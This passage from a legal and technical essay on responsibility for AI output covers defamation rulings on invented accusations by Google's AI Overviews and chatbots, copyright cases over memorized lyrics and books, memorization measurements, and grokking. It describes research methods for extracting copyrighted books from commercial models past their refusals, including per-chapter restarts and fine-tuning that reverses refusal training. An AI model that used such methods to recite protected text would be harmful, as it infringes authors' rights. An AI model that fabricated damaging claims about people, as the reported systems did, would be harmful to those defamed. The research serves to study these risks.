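| "An ex-employee says the director held back royalties" | The wording | Probable |
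| "The director held back royalties" | An allegation becomes a fact | Uncertain |
| "The director stole authors' royalties" | The accusation becomes one of theft | Unlikely |

Lawyers disagree about the second version. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) distinguishes extractive generation, which copies text from a source, from abstractive generation, which puts the content into new words. Goldman suggests that on one reading of *Bouck*, anything a model newly writes falls outside Section 230, which would leave only extraction protected. Volokh thinks an accurate restatement may still be immune, and borrows law professor Derek Bambauer's distinction between repackaging content and producing new meaning. Volokh's view fits the test better, since the accusation is equally false and damaging in either wording. But Crowell & Moring warned in August 2026 that courts had not yet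 decided the question, and that even a summary of user reviews might count as new content.

In the third version, the assistant only leaves something out, like the editor who deletes "not". But that editor turned an innocent sentence into a libel, whereas the article was probably libellous already, because defamation law often treats someone who repeats an accusation as if they had made it. The assistant made an existing accusation worse. Kozinski thought it important that a dating site had done nothing to "enhance the defamatory sting" of a user's false profile, which suggests that making an existing libel worse could be enough to lose immunity. He also told courts to resolve close cases in favour of websites, so that they would not have to fight endless lawsuits over what their users wrote. That reason is much weaker when the company's own software did the rewriting.

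## When courts attribute a model's output to the company

A company without Section 230 immunity can still win a libel case, because the person suing has to show that the statement counts as the company's own and, in the US, that the company was at fault. When a model recites a copyrighted text, the corresponding question is who made the copy. In both areas of law, the author of an output is whoever is legally responsible for it.

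### False claims about two Munich publishers

The most detailed ruling on invented statements comes from Germany and concerns a publishing house. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") when people typed the firm's name. Searching for the name and that word together brought up an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's generative AI and shown above the ordinary results. One Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the firm was known for dubious business practices. Two Overviews between them accused it of luring customers into subscriptions, billing them after phone calls that never took place and changing its name to avoid being traced. They also linked the firm and a subsidiary to companies that had no connection to either. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about another company, mentioned neither publisher.

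The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. In May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued a temporary injunction barring Google from repeating most of the accusations, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

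German courts can grant such an injunction without finding fault, so the main question was whether Google had made the statements or only helped other people publish theirs. LG München I held that the statements were Google's own. The Overviews used new wording and a structure found on none of the linked pages, with a summary, a list of the scam's typical features and advice for customers. Above all, they contained accusations that none of those pages made. Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced the Overviews.

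Both sides cited rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on two older features of Google's search engine:

| Feature | What Google shows | Google's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Search results (2018 ruling) | Links to other people's pages, with short extracts | It must act after notice of an obvious violation |
| Autocomplete (2013 ruling) | Search terms computed from users' queries | It must act once it knows of a possible violation |
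| AI Overviews (2026 ruling) | A finished answer in new words | It answers for the text as its own |

The Federal Court had protected search engines because people could not use the internet without them, and because their operators cannot investigate what strangers put on their own websites. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to Overviews. People can search without them, and Google can check an Overview against the linked pages without contacting anyone. The judges also saw a gap in protection under the search-engine rule, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites over accusations those websites had never made, and Google would have to act only if the falsehood was obvious.

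Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can follow the links. The judges compared these users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a self-contained claim there, even if readers could learn the truth from the article inside. An Overview would also be of little use if people had to check every link.

The invented connections justify holding Google responsible only for statements that no source contained. The court also attributed to Google some accusations that may have come from customer reviews, because the reviews did not contain them in those words. One was that the firm failed to unlock digital content after customers had paid for it. The court's reasoning goes too far if it means that rewording alone is enough, since an accurate paraphrase adds nothing to an accusation. A narrower justification is that the reviews were complaints by individual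 customers, whereas the Overview presented the same conduct as typical of the firm, which is a stronger claim.

The ruling leaves open when Google's duty to check an Overview begins. The judges said it might be reasonable for Google to wait until somebody complains, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained. The judges refused to ban two of the statements. The first was that the firm worked with a debt collector. This was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it. The second was a conclusion that readers might draw but that neither Overview stated.

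Google has announced an appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). If it loses, it could withdraw Overviews from Germany and keep its search engine running. Techdirt points out that a chatbot company does not have that option, because generated answers are its whole service.

### Robby Starbuck's 22 statements

In the US, a case like this depends much more on fault. In October 2025, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for $15 million. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly produced between August and October 2025, including that he had been convicted of assault, had shot a man in the leg and had been accused of raping a minor. Google did not contend that any of the statements was true. In July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google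 LLC*.

A judge who refuses to dismiss a case decides very little, especially in Delaware. The judge there must assume the facts in the complaint are true and ask whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Federal courts require the claim to be plausible, which is a higher standard.

The low standard helped Starbuck most where his evidence came from the chatbot. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck called the AI a habitual liar and then asked the court to believe it. Adams accepted both allegations for now, because she could not rule out that the software tracks its users and understands its own design. The admissions are weak evidence, because a language model can generate an exact number of users the same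 way it generates a false conviction, without drawing on any record.

Google argued only that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements, that Google had the required fault, or that he suffered damage. It did not raise Section 230, and it assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Adams therefore did not decide whether the 22 statements were Google's, and she expressly took no position on whether such claims are viable.

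A public figure suing for defamation in the US must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to prove this about the particular people responsible for the publication. This rule is harder to apply to a model's sentence that no employee wrote or saw than to a newspaper story, which an editor reads before it appears.

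Starbuck replies that he had warned Google. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, then wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, shortly before the first of the 22 statements. If those letters identified the same falsehoods and the responsible people ignored them, a jury could find that those people knew the statements were false. Neither side has shown the court the letters, so this is only a possibility. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that a Google spokesperson said the issues mostly concerned Bard, an earlier chatbot, and that the company had addressed them in 2023, which does not explain statements from 2025.

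### Why Mark Walters lost

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) began after a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and it produced a false statement that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist soon found out that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued, and a Georgia court reviewed the evidence and ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

The Georgia ruling rested partly on how readers would understand the statement. According to Adams, Google read the ruling as a two-part test of whether a reasonable reader could have been misled in that context and whether the actual reader believed the statement. ChatGPT had shown the journalist warnings about its accuracy, and he did not believe the accusation in the end.

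The other reason was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI had promoted ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make up information. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. That is a sensible reading of actual malice, since every newspaper knows that it will print some errors without knowing which ones. But a newspaper has people who might catch a particular error before it appears, while a company that automatically publishes millions of unread answers has set up a process in which nobody can. If only specific knowledge counts, such a company has little reason to look for falsehoods until somebody complains.

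Adams thought *Walters* gave Google little help at this stage. Delaware does not require that the recipient believed the statement, and she had no evidence of what warnings Google's users saw. If Google later proves it showed clear warnings, they may matter as much as they did in Georgia. The Munich judges were less receptive to such an argument. They observed that the Overviews contained no hint of unreliability, but also reasoned that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could have discovered the truth.

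### Nine songs in ChatGPT

Six months earlier, a case about recited text had come before different judges of the same Munich court. GEMA, which manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI had trained its models on these lyrics. GEMA's lawyers turned off web search and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of five lyrics and at least several lines of each of the others, mixed with invented lines. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), was mostly in GEMA's favor.

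The judges first asked whether the model itself contained copies. OpenAI argued that its weights only reflect relationships among words, learned from all of the training data. The judges considered the details of memorization irrelevant. Under EU and German law, a copy is any physical fixation from which people can perceive the work, with a device if necessary. An MP3 file is a copy of a recording even though it discards part of the sound. Weights are also a copy of a lyric if a simple question can recover the lyric from them, even if nobody can say which weights hold it.

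The same reasoning defeated OpenAI's main defence. EU law lets people copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns). This covers copying works to assemble a training set, but it doesn't cover lyrics that remain in the model's weights, because they are not there for further analysis.

The invented lines did not help OpenAI either, because the judges looked for what remained of the originals. Four lines of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", 15 words in German, were enough. GEMA also complained that ChatGPT had credited garbled versions to the lyricists. It lost that claim, partly because a person can object to being falsely credited only with someone else's work, and the garbled lyrics still counted as altered versions of the lyricists' own.

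LG München I decided who had made the copies on users' screens by asking who controlled the copying. OpenAI had selected the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture. Users' questions had prompted the output but had not determined its wording.

OpenAI tried to show that a user can be in control by giving ChatGPT a riddle with 13 parts, each with a one-word answer. The clues included another word for "without breath", the product of six and six, and the surname of the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup team. Together, the answers formed two lines from each of two of the songs. The judges agreed that a user who provokes an output might be in control, but thought the riddle showed how far GEMA's questions were from provoking one. The riddle's writer had to fix every word in advance, while GEMA's lawyers had supplied only a title.

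OpenAI could also have relied more on the fact that some tests used customized versions of ChatGPT, with an instruction describing it as an expert that knew all lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full. That instruction encourages recitation but doesn't supply any of the lyrics, so the words still came from OpenAI's model.

Treating OpenAI as the copier also took away several defences that a human copier might have had. German law allows some private copying, but only by natural persons. The exception for quotation requires engagement with the quoted work, and the exception for pastiche requires an artistic response to the original. The judges held that a model is capable of neither.

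Copyright damages, unlike an injunction, require fault. The judges found OpenAI at least negligent because it had known since 2021, from a study co-written by one of its researchers, that its models memorize training data. General knowledge of the problem was enough to prove negligence here, but not to prove actual malice in *Walters*. The case has gone on appeal to Munich's higher regional court.

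### London and Luxembourg

A week before the GEMA ruling, the High Court in London took a different view of what a model contains. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), Getty argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an unlawful copy of the photographs in its training data. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that weights are not a copy of photographs they do not store or reproduce. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

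The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich judges had many pages of output that matched the lyrics. In the English case, Getty had dropped its copyright claims about Stable Diffusion's output and accepted that the weights did not store its pictures. An English court could still find that a model's weights store a lyric if the model reproduces it on request. But the Munich court treated the ability to reproduce a work as enough to establish a copy, and it is unclear whether English judges would agree.

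The two courts reached similar conclusions about who is responsible for a model's output. Getty won a small part of its case under trade mark law because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated new pictures with imitations of Getty's watermarks. Stability blamed the users who had written the prompts, but the judge held the company responsible because it, not the users, controlled the training data.

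The EU's Court of Justice may settle the matter for Germany. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's chatbot reproduced parts of a news article when a user asked for a summary. In April 2025 the court received questions from Hungarian judges, including whether the chatbot's provider makes the copy when a user's prompt refers to the article. The case was still pending when the Munich judges ruled for GEMA, but they saw no need to send questions of their own.

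### Who makes the copy in the US

US courts discuss the same issue as "volitional conduct". A person can infringe copyright directly without knowing or intending it, so courts limit this liability to whoever does the copying. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record programmes on its remote servers. The Second Circuit held that a customer who pressed the record button made the copy, even though the company owned and ran the machines.

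Justice Scalia, dissenting in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), distinguished a copy shop from a video-on-demand service. Both respond automatically to customers, but the video service chooses which films to offer. An AI company is somewhere in between. It chose the training data, and without that choice the model could not recite the novel in passage (a). But it did not choose to offer that paragraph to anyone, and it probably did not know that the model could recite it.

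The comparison with the record button fits passage (a) poorly, because the cable customer chose the programme, whereas the user who asked about a publishing house did not ask for any part of a novel. Treating that user as the copier would make an innocent person directly liable and give the company that trained on the novel a defence. Someone who asks an image generator for a famous cartoon character is more like the cable customer, though that user does not supply the drawing.

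Whether the company or its users make the copies has mattered more since the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* in March 2026. If users make them, a copyright owner can sue the company only for secondary liability, which is responsibility for someone else's infringement. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were pirating music. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox and limited this kind of liability, so a company that merely knows that some of its customers infringe is now much safer.

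Midjourney soon cited the ruling in asking a California court to narrow a copyright infringement suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied in August 2026 that Midjourney was misreading the decision, which leaves room for claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement. A company can also be liable if it profits directly from infringement that it had the power to stop. Before *Cox*, a finding that users make the copies would have moved the argument to what the AI company knew. Now that finding could end many cases, so copyright owners have a stronger reason to argue that the company itself does the copying.

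### Does transformation change who answers?

In Munich, judges held companies responsible both for output that repeated songwriters' lyrics and for output that made new accusations. Their reasons were much the same. The company had built or introduced the system and offered it to the public, and the user's short prompt had not determined the words. *Walters* is consistent with this, since Walters lost on fault and on how the answer would be understood, and the court did not find that someone else was the speaker. To that extent, transformation affects which claim a person can bring more than who has to answer it.

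An important exception covers text that a company shows as someone else's. If Google had displayed only an extract from a page that accused the publishers, it would have had a search engine's protection, and the page's writer would have been the main person to sue. The text counted as Google's because Google had changed it. In copyright, by contrast, the source's owner has the best case against the company when the extract is exact. Suppose passage (b), the summary of three news articles, repeats a false and vividly worded sentence from one of them. Rewriting that sentence would weaken a copyright claim by the newspaper but, at least in Munich, strengthen a claim by the person it defames.

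Whether responsibility falls on the company or the user depends on a different factor, how much of the output the user dictated. The user did not ask for the novel's paragraph in (a) or the false conviction in (c), so the company's responsibility is clearer in both than in GEMA's case, where the lawyers had asked for the lyrics. If the user had pasted in the novel's paragraph and asked the assistant to repeat it, a court would have good reason to treat the user as the copier. The output would be identical to passage (a), so a court would need to see the prompt to tell the two cases apart.

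## How much models memorize

The GEMA and Getty rulings both depended on what a model's weights store, which researchers can measure. Memorization matters for authorship because a stored passage that a model recites still has its original author.

### Verbatim, near-verbatim and counterfactual

Researchers usually test for verbatim memorization by giving a model a 50-token passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the next 50 tokens, about 38 words. The match must be exact, so even one misplaced comma counts as a failure.

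Near-verbatim memorization allows small differences. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) count a continuation as near-verbatim if at most five edits would turn it into the original. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

Counterfactual memorization is about cause. Would the model produce this text if its training data had not included it? Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues introduced the idea in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They trained many models on random parts of a dataset, so that any given text was in the training data of some models and not of others. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition, which in slightly simplified notation is:

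$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[L(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S'\not\ni x}\big[L(A(S'),x)\big]$$

Here $A(S)$ is the model trained on the subset $S$, and $L$ is how accurately it predicts the text $x$. The first term averages over subsets that contain $x$ and the second over those that do not. If models trained on a paragraph predict 90% of its tokens correctly and models not trained on it predict 40%, the paragraph's score is 0.5.

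Common knowledge scores low because a model can learn it from many other documents. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), in an experiment that trained 400 models, the high-scoring texts were mostly unconventional ones, such as tables, bullet lists, multilingual pages and text in capitals. The models were tiny by current standards, and repeating the experiment with a large model would require training it hundreds of times.

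The counterfactual question is the right one for attribution, but its answer depends on what the researcher removes. If thousands of web pages quote a novel's famous opening line, removing one of them would hardly affect the model. The line would score near zero for that page, even though the model learned it from such copies. To test whether the model's output depends on the novelist's work, a researcher would have to remove every copy of the line.

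### One try and many tries

The usual test has the model pick its most probable token at every step, which gives a single yes or no. Real systems pick at random. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculate the probability $q$ that one try produces the passage. The chance that $n$ independent tries all fail is $(1-q)^n$, so the chance of getting the passage at least once is:

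$$P(\text{at least once})=1-(1-q)^n$$

In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Meta's Llama 1 13B, a model with 13 billion weights, has a 0.143 probability of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* word for word. The chance of at least one exact match rises to about 66% in seven tries and about 95% in twenty. The yes-or-no test misses this passage because the model's most probable choices lead to slightly different wording.

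If near-verbatim versions count, the probability of success in one try rises to at least 0.716, and the probability of success within three tries is about 98%, compared with 37% for the exact wording. The one-try probability is hard to calculate exactly because there are more than a trillion ways to replace just one or two of the 50 tokens. The method that Cooper and colleagues developed keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of those that end up close enough to the original. It can miss some versions, so the total is a minimum.

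The amount of memorization measured depends heavily on the test. For OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, 0.61% of Wikipedia passages count as extractable under the yes-or-no test for exact text, 1.42% under the probabilistic test for exact text, and 2.57% under the probabilistic test for near-verbatim text. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *Gatsby* failed the exact probabilistic test but passed the near-verbatim one. The model had no chance of producing the exact wording of 1,289 of them. Some of its versions differ from Fitzgerald's text only by a space next to a dash, a smaller change than any Jeffrey Snyder made to the Uncle Sam bank.

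### Why a long match is not luck

A random process can eventually produce any text, so a company might claim that its model recited a paragraph by chance. The formula helps check this claim by giving the number of tries a random process would take to produce the paragraph.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, estimated how likely a model is to produce a passage by chance by measuring text that it cannot have memorized. They paired four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after the training data ended. They removed older material that the later books quote, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". In the remaining text of the later books, the most predictable 50-token passage had a probability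 between about $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, depending on the book.

If a passage has a probability of $10^{-21}$, a 95% chance of seeing it once requires about $3\times10^{21}$ tries. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. A passage with a probability of 0.143 is more than $10^{20}$ times as likely. Fluent English and familiarity with an author's style and characters cannot explain a gap this large, so the model must have stored information about the particular words.

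This reasoning does not work for short matches. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on passages from articles written later:

| Length of the continuation | Reproduced, in the training data | Reproduced, written later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorization at 10 tokens is therefore just good guessing about how a sentence ends. The 0.04% at 50 tokens comes from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

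A match is also not evidence of memorization if the prompt supplies the words. When the researchers asked a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat a passage, it did so correctly for 70.1% of the passages in its training data and 70.6% of the passages outside it. For the same reason, OpenAI's riddle in the GEMA case was not evidence for or against storage. A model that copies a sentence from a news article the system has put in the prompt is not reciting from memory either.

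A model can memorize a passage that no user will ever see. By the standard used for the matched books, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 tries per passage (18.7% near-verbatim). The rest of the memorized text could matter to a court deciding whether the weights are a copy of the book, but it has no bearing on who wrote a particular output because it never appears in one.

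### Two hundred books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran the exact-text test on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half at random. The other half included popular books, obscure ones and works by writers who were suing Meta, so the 200 books are not a representative sample of Books3.

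The researchers tested a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book. They then calculated how much of the book lay in passages the model would reproduce with at least a given probability. The results for two novels are typical of the extremes. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% |
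|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3, which contains both novels, so having a book in the training data is not enough for a model to memorize it. Size does not fully explain memorization either. Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other companies memorized 4% and 6%, though these two may not have trained on the whole book. For most of the 200 books, even Llama 3.1 70B reproduced less than 2% of the text at the researchers' lowest probability threshold, 0.1%.

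At the other extreme, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening words of *Harry Potter*, and it generated almost the entire novel. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and few other books came close. Most of the differences from the original were in spacing, capitals and other formatting.

A low memorization score is weaker evidence than a high one, because short prompts can fail to bring out text that is in the model's weights. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

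The researchers also tested Phi 4, a model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Phi 4 reproduced only a few famous quotations in the book, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Coates did not write those words, and the model probably learned them from other sources. A match with a book therefore doesn't show that the book's author wrote the passage, or that the model learned it from that book.

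### Deployed models

Companies train their commercial systems to refuse requests for copyrighted text and often filter the output, so results for downloadable models may not carry over. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that come out in the right order in almost exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

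| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and its 4.0% reflects those refusals more than how much it had memorized. The researchers got more text when they restarted at each chapter, but even 4.0% of the novel is about 3,200 words.

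Most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books gave a recall of 10% or less. The exceptions included George Orwell's *1984*, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced almost in full. The researchers had mostly picked books they already knew Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, so an ordinary book would probably score lower. All four models are also more than a year old, and current systems may not give the same results.

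A recall of zero does not prove that an output copied nothing protected by copyright, because infringement does not require identical wording. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote, in different words, a scene in which George R. R. Martin's character Ser Waymar fights the Others in the snow and falls.

Refusals can also hide how much a model has stored. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, training them further on a small set of books. The models then reproduced as much as 85–90% of some copyrighted books outside that set. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels led models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors.

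The new training material did not contain the books the models recited, so it could not have taught them the text. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels instead had about the same effect, but training on machine-written stories brought out very little of the books' text. Liu and colleagues infer that the books were already in the weights and that more training on human-written books made the models recite them again. Their results for Llama 3.1 405B support this. The original model reproduced up to 92% of a book, the version trained to follow instructions reproduced 10.5–24.5%, and fine-tuning raised that to 49.7–80.3%.

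The percentages are less impressive than they look because they count every match of five or more words across 100 attempts at each excerpt. In the tests on unrelated authors, about three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. Since matches covered about 49% of the text on average, these long runs covered under 3% of it. Cooper and colleagues criticize the study for relying on short matches without measuring comparable text that the models had not seen. Liu and colleagues did run controls using unrelated books, and the level of chance matches was well below their results. The evidence is strongest for particular books, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where long runs from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of the text.

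Of the matching passages longer than 20 words that the fine-tuned GPT-4o produced, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the prompt described, often a part with similar content. A request on a related subject can therefore be enough to make a model reproduce a stored passage, at least if the model is fine-tuned. This bears directly on passage (a), the novel's opening paragraph, which the user never asked for.

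### Ordinary use

Most people who use an AI system are not trying to make it reproduce a novel. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave models from four companies 3,696 everyday writing tasks, such as a travel blog post or a film review. They searched for the answers in ten terabytes of web text, which stood in for the undisclosed training data, and counted exact matches of at least 50 characters.

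Such strings made up 7–15% of the average answer, depending on the model. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia entries had over 27%. The figures were similar for users' real conversations with somewhat older models.

Fifty characters is about 12 to 17 tokens, and many matches of that length are stock phrases. Two comparisons help separate these from memorized text. The median human-written text for comparable tasks had no matching strings, although some people who posted film reviews had plainly plagiarized. When the models wrote news stories about events in their training data, their text had almost twice as much overlap as when they wrote about later events. So memorization accounts for only part of the 7–15%.

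Only about 2.5% of the answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters, the length of a substantial paragraph. If the 0.01% rate held for a service that produced a million such answers a day, about 100 of them would contain a copied paragraph like passage (a), though any one user would rarely see one.

The newest comparable evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who also tested GPT-4o before fine-tuning it. They asked it to write excerpts in the style of particular authors, based on plot summaries of 81 copyrighted books. Such a request is more likely than most to produce copying, but no match was longer than 26 words.

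### What fits in the weights

Another approach is to measure the most a model can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of tokens. These sequences have no grammar or shared patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them.

The researchers measured storage in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Their vocabulary had 2,048 tokens, so identifying a random token takes 11 bits, and identifying a random sequence of 64 tokens takes 704. An untrained model gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 2,048. If training raises that to 1 in 2, only one bit of uncertainty is left, and the model has stored the other ten. The researchers added up the stored bits over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then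 levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, or parameter.

Estimates of how much a model memorizes depend on the experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, from models that memorized made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with a different family of models and found about 0.8 bits per weight.

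Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights and a training set of 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can store

$$8\times10^{9}\times3.6=2.88\times10^{10}\ \text{bits}\approx3.6\ \text{gigabytes}.$$

That is about 0.05% of the training set, or one bit for every 520 tokens. The share of the plain text is even smaller, because seven terabytes is less than half a byte per token and so must be a compressed size. The companies that say a model this size cannot contain its training data are right.

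But a book is tiny by comparison. A novel of 80,000 words has roughly 105,000 tokens. Fifteen bits are enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 32,000, so storing the novel without compression takes about 1.6 million bits. The same model has room for about 18,000 such novels at 3.6 bits per weight and about 4,000 at 0.8. It also needs that room for grammar, facts and everything else it has learned, but a few dozen complete novels would take up less than 1% of it.

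Measurements of individual books show that Llama 3.1 70B stored a small number of the books in Books3 largely or completely and most hardly at all. An average doesn't show this variation. The model had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. If the books were all the same length, that could mean it had stored 0.6% of every book, or all of 1,200 books and nothing from the rest.

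Repetition probably explains much of the difference. Every copy or quotation of a passage in the training data trains the model on the same words again, and people copy and quote popular books more often. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between how many ratings a book had on Goodreads and how much of it the models reproduced.

Repetition also helps explain a result that seems to contradict the book studies. Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. As the researchers added more text, the models reproduced less and less of it, until they completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. The models could have predicted the remaining matches without having seen them. The researchers conclude that reproducing a text does not necessarily prove memorization, since a model can also give the right answer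 to a sum it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues reply that this goes too far, because a match is good evidence of memorization when its probability is far above that of comparable unseen text. The two positions are compatible if Morris and colleagues are describing a typical passage that occurs once in a huge training set, while *Harry Potter* occurs many times.

Neither a low average nor a high figure for *Harry Potter* therefore shows whether a model memorized the work of the novelist in the publishing-house example. She needs a test of her own book on the model that produced the paragraph. Cooper and colleagues conclude that this variation is a problem for writers who sue as a group. Members of a class action have to show that they share the same facts, but a model may have stored a writer's most popular book and almost nothing from that writer's other work.

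## How models produce what was not in their training data

Most of what a language model writes matches no long passage in its training data, so the model must be able to do more than recite it. Researchers have watched this ability develop in networks small enough to analyze in detail.

### From storing sums to calculating them

The clearest case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues used a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, on which 100 + 20 = 7, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing.

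The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums outside the training data. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of those right as well. Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported this kind of delayed jump, known as grokking, in 2022.

By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It represents each number as a rotation around a circle. If each hour is a turn of 360/113 degrees, turning 100 hours and then 20 more ends in the same place as turning 7. The network does this at five speeds at once, turning $k$ times as fast for $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add $a$ and $b$, it gives every possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

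$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the importance of each speed. Suppose all five count equally, with $\alpha_k=1$. For 100 + 20, the right answer, 7, makes every cosine equal to 1 and scores 5. The neighbouring answer, 8, scores about −2 because most of its cosines are negative.

Nobody programmed this trigonometry into the network. To check that the network depended on it, the researchers removed the five speeds from its output, and its performance fell to chance. Removing everything else made it slightly better. They then used the same kind of test to follow the network through training:

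| Epochs | Inside the network | Sums it had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It stores the training sums | Mostly wrong |
| 1,400–9,400 | The rotation method develops alongside the stored answers | Mostly wrong |
| 9,400–14,000 | The stored answers fade | Nearly all right by the end |

The rotation method developed gradually, although the jump in test results looks sudden. The stored answers faded because of weight decay, a training setting that constantly shrinks the weights. Weight decay favours the rotation method because it works with smaller weights than a list of answers does. The networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar, and when they had enough training sums, their test results improved without a delay.

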